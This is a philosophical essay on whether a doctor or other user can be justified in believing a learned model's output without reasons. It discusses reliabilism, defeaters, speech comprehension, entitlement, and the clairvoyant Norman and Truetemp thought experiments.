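# Reliable Skill as a Ground for Trusting Learned Models Without Inferential Justification

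## What it means to trust an output without an inference behind it

A passenger on a railway platform hears a member of staff say that the train is late and believes it, without working it out from anything else. Few people would call the passenger unreasonable. In a hospital, a neural network classifies a scan as showing a tumour, and the doctor who submitted the scan believes it. The network's output comes with no reasons, and the doctor has none to add. Whether the doctor is as reasonable as the passenger, and why, is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

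Philosophers have compared the doctor's belief with more familiar ones. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, treats a model's output as evidence for its user and compares it with a thermometer reading and with another person's word. Neither comparison fits exactly, because people understand how a thermometer turns heat into a number, and a human speaker, unlike a model, can be held responsible for a false statement. Freiman (2023) rejects both comparisons for conversational systems, partly because theories of instruments deal with signs and indicators, whereas these systems produce sentences.

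### Inferential and non-inferential justification

A belief has inferential justification when other beliefs support it, either by entailing it or by making it probable. It has non-inferential justification when its support doesn't rest on other beliefs, as when someone looks out of the window and sees that it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the inferential kind with a belief that some rain will fall next week, which rests on the beliefs that the forecast calls for rain and that short-term forecasts for the area are almost always right. Believing that a tumour is present because a network's output is "tumour" and the network is almost always right is inferential in the same way.

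On one widely discussed principle of inferential justification, to be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing both E and that E makes P probable. A palm reader who predicts an early death from a short line on the hand fails the second condition, and would still fail it if palm lines happened to correlate with lifespan. Many philosophers reject the second condition as too strong, saying it confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that the belief is justified.

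The first condition alone starts a regress. If P needs support from E1, then E1 needs support too, say from E2, and so on. The chain can run in a circle, go on forever, or stop at a belief that needs no support from another belief. A circle seems to give no support, and finite minds cannot complete an infinite chain of reasoning. So if anyone is justified in believing anything, some beliefs must be justified without inference. Coherentists reject this conclusion because they think beliefs support one another as a web. Infinitists hold that a person only needs to be able to give a further reason at each point, however far the questioning goes.

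Even if the regress argument works, it doesn't settle which beliefs are justified without inference. The usual examples are modest, such as the belief that one has a headache or that black is not white. A verdict about a tumour does not obviously belong with these, and the passenger's belief is a less clear case than it looks. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, describes a cook, Zinar, who hears Elif say "I'm hungry" in Kurmanji and comes to believe that she said so. Zinar cannot tell by reflection how the belief arose or what makes it rational. There is some reason to call it inferential, but it is hard to find premises that Zinar already justifiably believed. Malmgren concludes that, on the standard accounts, the division into inferential and non-inferential cannot be both exclusive and exhaustive. The same difficulty applies to the passenger's understanding of what the member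 of staff said, and the passenger must also accept that it is true. Tyler Burge uses the word "entitlement" for warrant that a person has without possessing reasons or being able to state them.

### Internalism, externalism and Goldman's definition

Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer on reflection, and externalists deny this. Some internalists require instead that it be part of the believer's mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* states the dispute in terms of duplicates. For an internalist, two thinkers who are internally alike are justified in believing the same things. Suppose two doctors have the same training and memories, and each sees the same verdict from a separate network, but a faulty update ruined one of the networks overnight. An internalist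 must count the doctors as equally justified, while an externalist can say that only the doctor with the working network is justified.

This distinction differs from the one between inferential and non-inferential support. An internalist can accept that seeing rain justifies belief in rain without any argument, since the visual experience is open to reflection. Internalists have more difficulty with a belief whose only merit is that it came from a good source, when the believer has no idea that the source is good.

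Externalists have an influential account of such cases. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation have something in common, which is that they often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. From this came the basic principle of reliabilism: if a person's belief results from a reliable cognitive belief-forming process, the belief is justified. Goldman described reliability as a tendency to produce beliefs that are true rather than false and gave no formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it as a truth-ratio:

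reliability of a process = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces

A process that yields 1,000 beliefs, 930 of them true, has a reliability of 0.93. Nobody has fixed the threshold for justification, but it must be well above 0.5 and need not reach 1, so a justified belief can be false. The ratio also depends on how one describes the process ("reading scans" or "reading chest scans from this machine"), which philosophers call the generality problem. Goldman deliberately left open whether a process's tendency to produce true beliefs means its actual long-run frequency or how it would perform in realistic circumstances that never occur, because the everyday notion of justification is vague on this point.

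The principle needs an adjustment for reasoning, because even good reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises. Goldman therefore required only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true, and that the premises themselves be justified. Processes that take no beliefs as input, such as perception, must be reliable outright. Reliabilism also stops the regress of justification this way, because the chain of support ends in a reliable process, and no one needs an argument that the process is reliable.

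Goldman did not assume that people with justified beliefs can state their justification, or even know that they have one. Someone may have learned a fact from excellent evidence and since forgotten the evidence. Goldman also mentioned savants who cannot report the computations they perform. Reliabilism fits well with naturalistic epistemology, which Kappel (2010, *Naturalistic Epistemology*) describes as a cluster of views on which epistemology should be reconciled with empirical science or even draw on it. If justification depends on reliability, experiments can provide evidence about whose beliefs are justified. Beddor (2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*) still ranks reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, but grants that it faces well-known problems.

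Goldman amended the theory in the same paper to handle the following case. Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories of it. Jones keeps believing his memories. They come from a reliable process, but he no longer seems justified because he ignores strong evidence against them. Goldman therefore also required that believers have no other reliable process available, such as properly weighing evidence they already have, that would have led them to give up the belief.

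The parents' story is a defeater, meaning information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. McGrath sets out John Pollock's distinction between two types. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the belief itself, as a biopsy showing healthy tissue would be evidence against the belief that there is a tumour. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the link between the belief and its ground, as when the doctor learns that the network gives erratic verdicts on images from this scanner. The scan may still show a tumour, but the verdict is no longer a reason to think so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains that some philosophers also use the word for facts the believer has never heard of, which can prevent a belief from being knowledge while leaving it justified.

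### How gradient descent produces a model

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a scan, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sums through simple functions. It repeats these steps layer by layer to produce an output. The output might be a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of a tumour. Before training, the weights are more or less random, so the outputs are too.

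Training needs examples whose right answers are known. The training program runs an example through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the right answer. It then works out the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

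new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5 and multiplies its input by that weight, so an input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 1.44. Gradient descent repeats this step over many examples, adjusting up to billions of weights at once. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the word or word fragment that comes next. Developers often later score whole answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

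People write the network's layout, loss and update step, but nobody writes a rule such as "if the mass has a ragged edge, report a tumour". Training produces a list of weights, and anyone who has the list can repeat every multiplication without finding a line that states a ground for the verdict. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, describe weights as abstract mathematical objects that blend many sources of data and that humans cannot interpret. The weights still have structure, and researchers can recover some of it, including multi-step computation that never appears in the output.

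Gradient descent reinforces any regularity that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would count it as a reason. Vandenburgh discusses a network that learned to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, which differed in the amount of empty space above the patient's shoulders, and the network relied partly on that difference. It scored very well in testing. A doctor who learned this would have an undercutting defeater for the network's verdicts, but there was no written rule that could have revealed the problem beforehand.

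### Answers with and without visible reasoning

Language models add a complication that a simple scan classifier does not, because they can work through a problem in text before they answer. This text is called visible reasoning. A language model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. When asked whether 391 is prime, it may output "no" at once, or it may first write "17 × 23 = 391" and then "no".

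A user who checks a model's line of reasoning by multiplying 17 by 23 has an ordinary inferential justification for the answer, which would be just as good if a stranger had written the line. A user who reads the line without checking it gains less, because accepting the answer then depends on trusting the reasoning as well. The line also doesn't establish how the model arrived at the answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can produce a plausible explanation from whether that explanation is connected to the structure of the model's behaviour. A sound argument can justify the reader in accepting the answer whether or not it has that connection.

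### Three places where an inference may be missing

When someone says that a model's output has "no inference behind it", the missing inference could be in any of these places:

1. Inside the model. The computation may or may not pass through intermediate results that serve as premises for the answer.
2. In the user's grounds for the content. The user may or may not have reasons that concern the tumour itself, such as the shape of a mass on the scan or an argument that the user has checked.
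3. In the user's grounds for relying on the source. The user may or may not have reasons to think that this model gives correct verdicts on scans like this one.

Three doctors who receive the same verdict can differ in these respects. Dr Adams looks at the scan, sees a ragged mass and agrees with the verdict, so Adams has grounds for its content that don't depend on what happened inside the network. Dr Baker cannot interpret the scan but has read that the network was right on 940 of 1,000 checked cases, and reasons that because the model is usually right, this output is probably right. Dr Clark reads the verdict and believes it, much as the passenger believed the member of staff.

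Neither Baker nor Clark can say what in the image indicates a tumour, but Baker has made an inference, of the same form as the one from the weather forecast. If Baker's belief is justified, ordinary inductive reasoning can explain why, without a theory of non-inferential justification. Only Clark's belief is a test of such a theory. Goldman makes the same distinction in a footnote about an imaginary world where wishful thinking reliably comes true. There is no puzzle about why people there are justified if they have learned by induction that wishful thinking works and reason from that. The interesting case is someone who believes what they wish without reasoning this way.

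*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in everyday conversation people by default treat a chatbot's output as something they have been told, while researchers and developers may treat it as data to verify. Its evidence is introspection, product design, and habits such as arguing with chatbots or citing them. This evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how common people like Clark are.

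Baker's route has its own difficulty, because the premise that the network is usually right also needs support. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) holds that ordinary people affected by a model's decisions cannot reasonably be expected to evaluate its reliability. Doing so takes statistical and computational expertise, so the work falls to developers and the authorities that use the model. Baker therefore probably took the figure of 940 from somebody's report. Unless Baker can check that report, the inference about the source ends in taking a person's word, which only moves the regress of reasons back a step.

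Proposals for justifying trust in models differ in which gap they fill. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines the transparency view as the view that users are justified when someone has shown them the path through the algorithm to the output and they have reasons to believe that the algorithm took it. This gives users information about the inside of the model, but they may still not know whether the path is a good one, as the shoulder example shows.

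### Whether the model knows and whether the user is justified

A thermometer can justify a belief about the temperature without knowing anything. Similarly, a doctor could be justified in believing the output of a network that has no beliefs. Even if the network did know about the tumour, the doctor might not be justified in believing it if she had good reason to distrust it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs or knowledge in the human sense, but proposes to assess their outputs as knowledge claims. Others are more willing to ask what it would take for a model to have beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* summarises a 2025 proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who look for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use rather than relying on a single verbal report.

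Goldman's definition concerns beliefs, so it applies to the network only if the network has beliefs. It applies to the doctor either way. Goldman, with some hesitation, limited belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system. On that reading, the network is part of the doctor's surroundings, like a clock on the wall, and the process to assess is how the doctor responds to it. Vandenburgh points out that if the doctor accepts every output the network gives, the chance of forming a true belief equals the network's accuracy over the relevant cases. A doctor who would believe whatever any program displayed is following a different and much worse process, even when the program in use is excellent.

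## Language use and perception as evidence about knowledge

When the passenger on the platform understood that the train was late, no rule of English grammar came to mind, and most passengers couldn't have stated the relevant rules if asked. Naturalists in epistemology treat this as evidence about what knowledge requires. Their argument is short:

1. People understand speech and perceive objects without premises that they could state.
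2. What they find out in these ways is among the clearest knowledge that anyone has.
3. So a norm on which knowledge always needs premises that the knower can state is wrong about knowledge.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. A sceptic will reject the second. Someone who thinks hearers reason unconsciously may want to reject the first, but this is harder than it looks, because hearers could not state their unconscious premises.

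The usual reason for letting a verdict about ordinary cases outweigh a principle is that philosophers normally expect the right criteria of justified belief to leave people with roughly the knowledge they reflectively think they have. *The Pathologies of Standard Analytic Epistemology* (Bishop and Trout, 2005) quotes Jaegwon Kim giving this reason. A criterion on which hardly anyone knows what anyone else has said fails badly by that standard.

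The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* quotes Richard Grandy's view that "ought" implies "can" for beliefs as it does in ethics, so nobody is at fault for not following a strategy that human minds cannot carry out. This excuses hearers who cannot state their grammar, but it doesn't show that they have knowledge. An incurable wishful thinker has the same excuse, and wishful thinking doesn't give anyone knowledge.

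### Reid, Quine and Kornblith

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wanted philosophers to study the mind by observation and experiment, as anatomists study the body. His defence of the faculties in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) is an argument from parity. The sceptic refuses to trust perception without an argument for its reliability, yet trusts reasoning without one. Reid replied that both faculties came from the same maker, who could have made both faulty if he made one faulty. Anyone who distrusts perception for want of an argument should therefore distrust reasoning too, which would leave them no means of arguing. Reid also compared perception with language. A sensation is a sign, and the mind passes from it to the object without reasoning, much as a listener passes from words to what they mean.

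The parity argument removes one reason for ranking perception below reasoning, but it doesn't show that either is reliable. It also concerns faculties that nobody can do without, whereas a doctor can work without a scan classifier.

W. V. Quine reached a similar position by considering why the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century had failed to rebuild knowledge of the world out of sensory experience. They needed to define talk of physical objects in sensory terms, and to derive truths about objects from truths about sensations. In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969), Quine argued that neither was possible. Most statements have sensory consequences only as parts of a larger theory, so they can't be translated into sensory terms one by one. And no set of past observations entails a generalisation or a prediction. If nobody can justify science from a starting point outside it, Quine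 thought, philosophers may as well use science to study how people get from a "meager input" at the senses to a "torrential output" of theory, which would make epistemology a chapter of psychology.

Naturalists are willing to use perception in defending perception, and induction in defending induction, which philosophers had traditionally refused to do. Kappel thinks this change is the most important and most disputed step here. It lets naturalists test eyesight with an eye chart, even though somebody has to look at the chart, and likewise check a scan classifier against biopsies.

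Hilary Kornblith goes further than Quine in saying what knowledge is. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Kornblith holds that epistemology is about knowledge itself rather than anyone's concept of it. Chemists found out what aluminium is by examining aluminium, not by asking what people would call by that name. Kornblith thinks that knowledge is a natural kind too, and that scientists who study animal behaviour already investigate it. Suppose a plover leads a fox away from its nest. Its true belief about where the fox is helps to explain why the trick worked this time. To explain why plovers can form such beliefs at all, a biologist has to say that natural selection preserved the capacity because it regularly produces true beliefs, which help plovers to survive and breed. This explanation relies on the category of reliably produced true belief, which Kornblith identifies with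 knowledge. On this view, a plover can know where the fox is without stating any premises.

This version of the argument relies much less on intuitions about who knows what. Its weak point is instead the claim that the category biologists need is knowledge. A critic can grant that biologists need the category but deny that people are asking about it when they ask whether a doctor knows that there is a tumour.

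### Whether hearers infer what speakers say

Language is the best place to test the first premise, because the hearer's grammar is very complex and linguists know a good deal about it. Pettit (2010) sets out two views in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension*. On the inferential view, people hear an utterance and work out what the speaker said from knowledge, possibly tacit, of the language and the context. On the perceptual view, fluent listeners hear what the speaker said, just as they see a desk in front of them. Both sides accept that comprehension involves a complicated, mostly unconscious process that draws on the hearer's command of the language. They disagree about whether that command is part of the hearer's grounds for believing that the speaker said it.

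Pettit makes the disagreement precise by comparing knowledge with perceptual experience. Knowledge supports further beliefs only because it has support of its own. A visual experience of a desk supports the belief that a desk is there, but nobody needs evidence to have the experience. If command of a language resembles knowledge, speakers need evidence that their grammar is correct, and they may well not have enough. Nearly everyone agrees that children's language learning depends partly on something inborn. If so, the speech they hear can produce the right grammar in them without being sufficient evidence for it.

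The obvious evidence for the perceptual view is the experience of listening. An unfamiliar language sounds like a stream of noise, while a stranger's phone call in one's own language is hard to shut out. Elizabeth Fricker argued that this experience is the hearer's ground for belief about what was said. If it seems to me that you said it rained in Berlin, that is enough for me to believe you said so, unless I have contrary evidence. Pettit accepts the perceptual view but not this argument for it. If someone asks how you know that Smith accused Jones of theft, you can answer "I heard him say it." Answering "it seemed to me that he did" sounds like backing down. An inferentialist can also say that a fast inference would feel immediate. Vernazzani (2025), in *Language Comprehension and the Rhythm of Perception*, instead explains the feeling by changes in the rhythm of the senses during listening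 and reading.

The main evidence that understanding speech requires inference comes from context. In "The policeman arrested the robber. He was wearing a mask", most people take "he" to be the robber because of what they know about robbers. Jason Stanley concluded that hearers constantly make inferences about content. Gasparri and Murez (2019), in *Hearing Meanings*, call this the objection from context. They describe a reply from Berit Brogaard, who defends the view that hearers perceive meanings in *In defense of hearing meanings* (2016). Brogaard holds that context usually adjusts perception from the top down, without any inference. At least some uses of context seem to take more effort than that. Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, tracked listeners' eyes while they worked out what a speaker was referring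 to. Listeners settled on the target early only when their own perspective and the speaker's both singled it out. When the two perspectives conflicted, listeners looked at the target less and responded more slowly.

Pettit's strongest evidence comes from people with brain damage. People with face blindness see faces clearly but cannot recognise them. People with meaning deafness can hear and repeat words, and still speak and read, but have great difficulty understanding speech. One patient, HN, when asked to point to a cup, repeated the word, spelled it aloud, wrote it down, read it, said "Oh, cup" and pointed at once. HN could hear the word and knew what it meant, so if understanding speech only required combining the two, HN should have understood it without writing it down. The likelier explanation is that a specialised mechanism interprets words, and that the damage had disconnected it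 from hearing.

Experiments on priming support the same conclusion. People recognise "doctor" as a word faster after "nurse" than after "banana", even when the first word flashes up too briefly for anyone to identify. Information about the first word's meaning affects how quickly the person responds, although the person is not using it.

Grammar is an even clearer case. The pronoun "he" can refer to either man in "When he donned a mask, the policeman arrested the robber", but to neither in "He donned a mask, when the policeman arrested the robber". Linguists explain the difference by a constraint called Principle C, which, roughly, prevents a pronoun from referring to the same thing as a noun phrase below it in the sentence's structure. Very few speakers could state this principle. A linguist who came to doubt it would still hear the second sentence the same way, just as two lines in an optical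 illusion still look unequal after we measure them and find them equal.

Pettit concludes from this that it makes sense to ask whether a person's reasons are good enough, because a person can revise beliefs in the light of reasons. The part of the mind that parses sentences cannot do that. We can ask whether it is accurate, and it must be reliable to give anyone knowledge, but it makes no sense to ask what evidence it has for Principle C. The person may be the one who chooses between the readings that the grammar leaves open, and reasons do matter to that choice. This division between parser and person seems the best answer to Stanley, since it allows for inference about robbers without requiring inference about syntax.

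People may not literally hear meanings. Gross (2022), in *Is there an empirical case for semantic perception?*, examines the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Brogaard takes this as evidence that people perceive meaning. But when people name the colour aloud, the irrelevant word "put" and the nonsense word "hix" also slow them down, which suggests that some of the interference arises later, when they retrieve the word to say. When people press a button instead, only colour words interfere, but Gross thinks that this could also happen after perception. He proposes that there could be a fast step from perception to a concept that is neither perception nor inference, a possibility that both sides of the debate tend to overlook. For example, petrified wood still looks like wood to someone who knows it isn't, but that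 doesn't show that vision itself represents wood.

Psycholinguists use the word "infer" freely. Kuperberg and Jaeger (2015) describe comprehension as a predictive system whose goal is to infer the message that the speaker intended. Readers stumble when a sentence turns out to have a different structure from the one they expected, which is a familiar piece of evidence for this view. But inference within the comprehension process is separate from whether the hearer has premises that serve as grounds, just as the steps inside a network are separate from the doctor's reasons for believing its output.

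The third step of the naturalist argument holds whichever side is right about comprehension, because even if hearers rely on tacit premises about syntax, they cannot state them.

This kind of justification can be defeated. Grodniewicz (2022), in *The justification of comprehension-based beliefs*, discusses a case devised by Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Hans takes a drug that makes patients confuse the sounds "h" and "r", and his doctor has warned him about this effect. He hears Sven say something that sounds like "I have too many bad rabbits", but he isn't justified in believing that Sven said that. Balcerak Jackson took the case to show that hearers depend on justified beliefs about which words the speaker uttered. Grodniewicz replies that the doctor's warning is an ordinary undercutting defeater, and that a reliable process of comprehension can justify a belief directly if there is no such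 defeater.

Grodniewicz also distinguishes knowing what someone said from knowing that it is true. The evidence about grammar and brain damage concerns only knowledge of what was said. Dr Clark, who believed the network's verdict without reasoning about it, may know without inference that the screen reads "tumour". Dr Clark's belief that there is a tumour is a further belief, and the study of comprehension doesn't explain what would justify it.

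### What entitlement requires

Tyler Burge has the most developed account of warrant without reasons. In *Entitlement* (2020), he calls a belief justified when the force of its warrant comes at least partly from a reason in the believer's psychology, and he calls all other warrant "entitlement". A reason must be able to serve as a step in reasoning, so it must have the form of a proposition. In Burge's view, perceptual states don't have that form and are accurate or inaccurate rather than true or false. A perception can therefore warrant a belief without being a reason for it.

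Burge puts three conditions on entitlement to a perceptual belief. The process that runs from stimulation of the senses through perception to belief must reliably produce accurate perceptions and true beliefs. Its reliability must rest on relations to the environment that help explain why beliefs of this type tend to be true. And the process must be working properly when it produces the belief. The believer need not be able to formulate any of this, even unconsciously.

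These conditions allow a false belief to be warranted when a perceptual system that is working well meets misleading circumstances. They also exclude true beliefs that come from a malfunction, which Burge argues could not be knowledge even if the malfunction reliably produced true beliefs. Glasses count as part of a person's competence, but a truth-finding machine would not if a benevolent scientist had secretly connected the person to it. Burge does not decide the hard cases between these two, which presumably include a doctor who knowingly consults a network.

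Burge holds that even when people have an entitlement to a belief, the belief is defective if they disregard accessible information that counts against it. He also holds that people who can reflect do worse if they fail to do so when reflection would bear on their warrant. A warranted true belief is not always knowledge. Someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a bowl are red has warrant for believing that the first ball drawn will be red, but may not know this even if the ball turns out to be red. Dr Baker's belief looks similar because it rested on the network's record, although the network's verdict does at least depend on this patient's scan.

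### Sellars and Brandom on giving reasons

Wilfrid Sellars would have said that all this leaves out what makes a report knowledge. A parrot can learn to say "red" only when something red is in view, but nobody thinks it knows anything about colours. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars argued that an observation report needs authority and that the observer must recognise that authority, which means knowing that such reports are reliable signs of the facts. He held that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons". He did not claim that observers infer what they see. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom reads him as holding that observation takes two distinct abilities, the ability to respond reliably to different stimuli and the ability to take up a position in the game of giving and asking for reasons.

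This seems to start a regress, because knowing that one's reports are reliable appears to require earlier observations. Sellars replied that a person can now know that past reports were reliable without having known it when making them. That breaks the regress, but it means small children don't yet know what they see, and animals never do. Kornblith treats the case of animals as evidence against the requirement. Sellars and Brandom can say that animals have a simpler kind of responsiveness, so the example alone won't persuade them.

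Speech is a harder case for philosophers like Brandom who tie knowledge to giving and asking for reasons. Nobody can exchange reasons without understanding what other people say, and speakers understand each other long before they could defend their interpretations. If they had to defend each interpretation first, they could never start exchanging reasons. Brandom can answer that understanding speech and giving reasons develop together, but then speakers must often understand each other without reasons while they are still learning to give them.

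Brandom concedes the point the naturalist argument needs, that a person may know something through reliability alone in isolated cases. He denies only that all knowledge could be like this, since creatures who never regarded anyone as reliable would be more like thermometers than thinkers. That seems right. Clark may not need reasons for relying on the network, but a hospital where nobody could say whether the network was reliable would be in a much worse position.

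Brandom also argues against reliability itself. Suppose someone looks at a real barn in a county full of barn façades, in a state where nearly all the barns are real. The person's barn-spotting is reliable relative to the state but not relative to the county. Brandom thinks that nothing in nature determines which boundary is right, so objective probabilities don't settle whether the person knows that it is a barn. This is a form of the generality problem. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that the problem does not undermine an account on which non-inferential knowledge is a matter of how well belief tracks the truth, measured by conditional probabilities.

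### Kim's objection and the appeal to prediction

Kim objected that Quine had changed the subject by no longer evaluating whether beliefs are justified. To ask whether some input is evidence for a belief is to ask whether the belief ought to rest on it. A psychologist can describe how stimulation causes a superstition as readily as how it causes a discovery, and the description alone doesn't settle which is justified. Kim did accept that epistemic properties depend on natural ones, so that two believers who were alike in every natural respect could not differ in justification.

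Quine later answered that normative epistemology is a branch of engineering, the technology of finding truth. Kappel explains that this makes a norm conditional advice, of the form "if you want true beliefs, use this method." Quine seems to have regarded the desire for truth as optional. Kornblith argues that it isn't, because people need true beliefs to get whatever else they care about. His argument satisfactorily explains why reliability matters, but it doesn't settle how reliable a method must be to justify a belief.

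The argument from speech and perception largely avoids Kim's objection, because its second premise is already evaluative. It starts from the judgement that hearers know what speakers say, rather than deriving a norm from a description of the brain. It then uses psychology to show that hearers have no premises they could state.

Bishop and Trout distrust exactly that kind of starting point. They argue that mainstream epistemologists test theories against their own considered judgements, and so end up describing how a small and unusual group of people talk about knowledge. When those epistemologists go on to tell others what to believe, they are deriving "ought" from "is" too. Bishop and Trout would rather begin with research on which methods of reasoning get things right. Their best example is a rule that Lewis Goldberg published in 1965 for telling psychotic from neurotic psychiatric patients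 by their scores on five scales of a personality questionnaire:

x = (L + Pa + Sc) − (Hy + Pt)

The rule diagnoses a patient as neurotic if the patient's score, x, is below 45, and as psychotic otherwise. It was right for 70 per cent of 861 patients. The 29 clinical judges scored between 55 and 67 per cent, and the 13 with doctorates did no better than the 16 students. Bishop and Trout conclude that people ought to use the rule for a preliminary diagnosis. They list neural networks among the predictive models in this tradition. They judge methods by reliability and ease of use, and neither standard requires anyone to understand why a method works.

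This version of naturalism comes closest to recommending learned models, but it supports less than it might appear to. A clinician who adopts Goldberg's rule because of its results is, like Baker, reasoning from a premise, in this case those results. People can also inspect the rules in the worked examples, including a sum of five scores and simple credit-scoring formulas. And the best available method can still be a poor basis for belief. A clinician should prefer a rule that is right 70 per cent of the time to a colleague who is right 60 per cent, but should not be at all sure of any particular diagnosis.

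### From "not always necessary" to "sufficient"

Understanding speech and seeing a desk are both clear cases of knowledge without statable premises. Either one is enough to refute the claim that knowledge always requires such premises, so Clark's inability to give a reason is not by itself a fault in his belief about the tumour.

Language use and perception cannot show that reliability is enough for knowledge, because they have other features in common. People use their eyes and ears in the environments where they learned to use them, have usually had no warning against trusting them, and correct one another's mistakes every day. Any of these features might also contribute to knowledge. Philosophers have tried to test whether reliability is enough by imagining people who have it and little else, such as Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant Norman and Keith Lehrer's Truetemp, who has a thermometer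 in his head without knowing it.

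## Thought experiments about reliable beliefs held without reasons

In BonJour's thought experiment, Norman is clairvoyant, and his strong hunches are always right. He has never checked any of them, and he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, with no accompanying image or experience. He believes it, and it is true.

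BonJour published the case in 1980, and Beddor sets out the accompanying argument. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, that belief is irrational because he has no reason for it, so it can't support his belief about where the president is. If he doesn't think he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as an "unfounded hunch". BonJour concludes that Norman's belief about the president isn't justified in either case.

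Lehrer published the case of Mr Truetemp in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a device called a tempucomp in Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. It also makes him accept these thoughts unreflectively. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never looks at a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether he knows this and answers, "Surely not."

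The Norman case is meant to refute the basic principle of reliabilism, that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. The Truetemp case is meant to refute the matching claim that a true belief from a reliable process is knowledge. Neither case counts against the weaker claim that reliability is necessary for justification or knowledge. Both are also consistent with the evidence from speech and perception, which showed only that knowledge doesn't always need premises the knower can state.

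BonJour and Lehrer both want to draw the stronger, internalist conclusion that Norman's and Truetemp's beliefs are defective because the two lack accessible reasons for thinking them likely to be true. The cases alone don't establish this, because something else could be missing. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo also argues that BonJour's case against externalism relies on a highly questionable idea of epistemic rationality and responsibility.

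### What Norman and Truetemp might lack

Goldman replied in 1986 that BonJour's description of Norman is hard to believe. A man with a clairvoyant power would surely have noticed by now that he had beliefs he couldn't explain and that they usually turned out to be true. Norman hasn't noticed this, so he ought to conclude that he probably has no such power. On this view, his lack of evidence for the power counts as evidence against it and defeats his clairvoyant belief.

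Beddor tests this reply with Baby Norman, who believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to notice an absence of evidence, so he has no defeater. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, or at least much better justified than the adult's. That verdict supports Goldman's diagnosis, though some people still feel that the baby's clairvoyant beliefs are less justified than his visual ones.

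Beddor extends the diagnosis to Truetemp, who knows that ordinary people can't tell the exact temperature by thinking about it and has no reason to suppose that he is different. But unlike Norman, Truetemp has noticed that he keeps having thoughts he can't explain, which is half of the evidence that Goldman says a person with a special power would have. He could easily get the other half by checking the thoughts against a thermometer. So he seems at fault more for failing to collect evidence he has a reason to want than for ignoring evidence he already has.

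Reliabilists who rely on defeaters must also explain defeat without using notions such as evidence, because they want to define justification without them. Goldman's 1979 definition appealed to other reliable processes that the believer could have used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports counterexamples to it, including cases where one defeater defeats another. Ghijsen (2016), in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically*, argues that the existing reliabilist replies to both cases fail. He proposes that people have mechanisms for monitoring their own beliefs, and that a belief is defeated when these mechanisms, working properly, would count against it.

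Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, denies that Truetemp's beliefs are reliably formed. In Lehrer's story, the device first makes Truetemp *think of* a temperature, and he then accepts the thought. Someone who accepts puzzling, intrusive thoughts without reflection would accept false ones just as easily. Truetemp's beliefs have all been true, but that doesn't guarantee reliability, which depends on what the process tends to produce.

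A critic can answer that the device also causes Truetemp to accept the thoughts, so if he accepts only thoughts the device produces, the whole process is reliable. Nagel agrees that readers can understand the case this way with some effort, but thinks they then find it hard to judge. They have to imagine someone forming a belief without any self-consciousness while the story keeps drawing attention to how strange the belief should seem to him.

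John Greco would add to reliabilism the condition that the belief come from stable dispositions that are part of the person's cognitive character and well integrated with their other dispositions. One sign of poor integration is that a disposition rarely produces beliefs, or produces beliefs with little relation to the person's other beliefs. That describes Norman if he has had only one hunch, but we could easily change the story so that he has one every day. It hardly describes Truetemp, who thinks about the temperature constantly.

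Greco also says that an integrated disposition must respond to counterevidence. This seems to me to give the right result for Truetemp, because the device makes him accept its outputs unreflectively. But nothing in Norman's story implies that he would ignore the evening news if it showed the president in Chicago. To conclude that Norman is unjustified, Greco has to say that Norman already has counterevidence, which repeats Goldman's reply.

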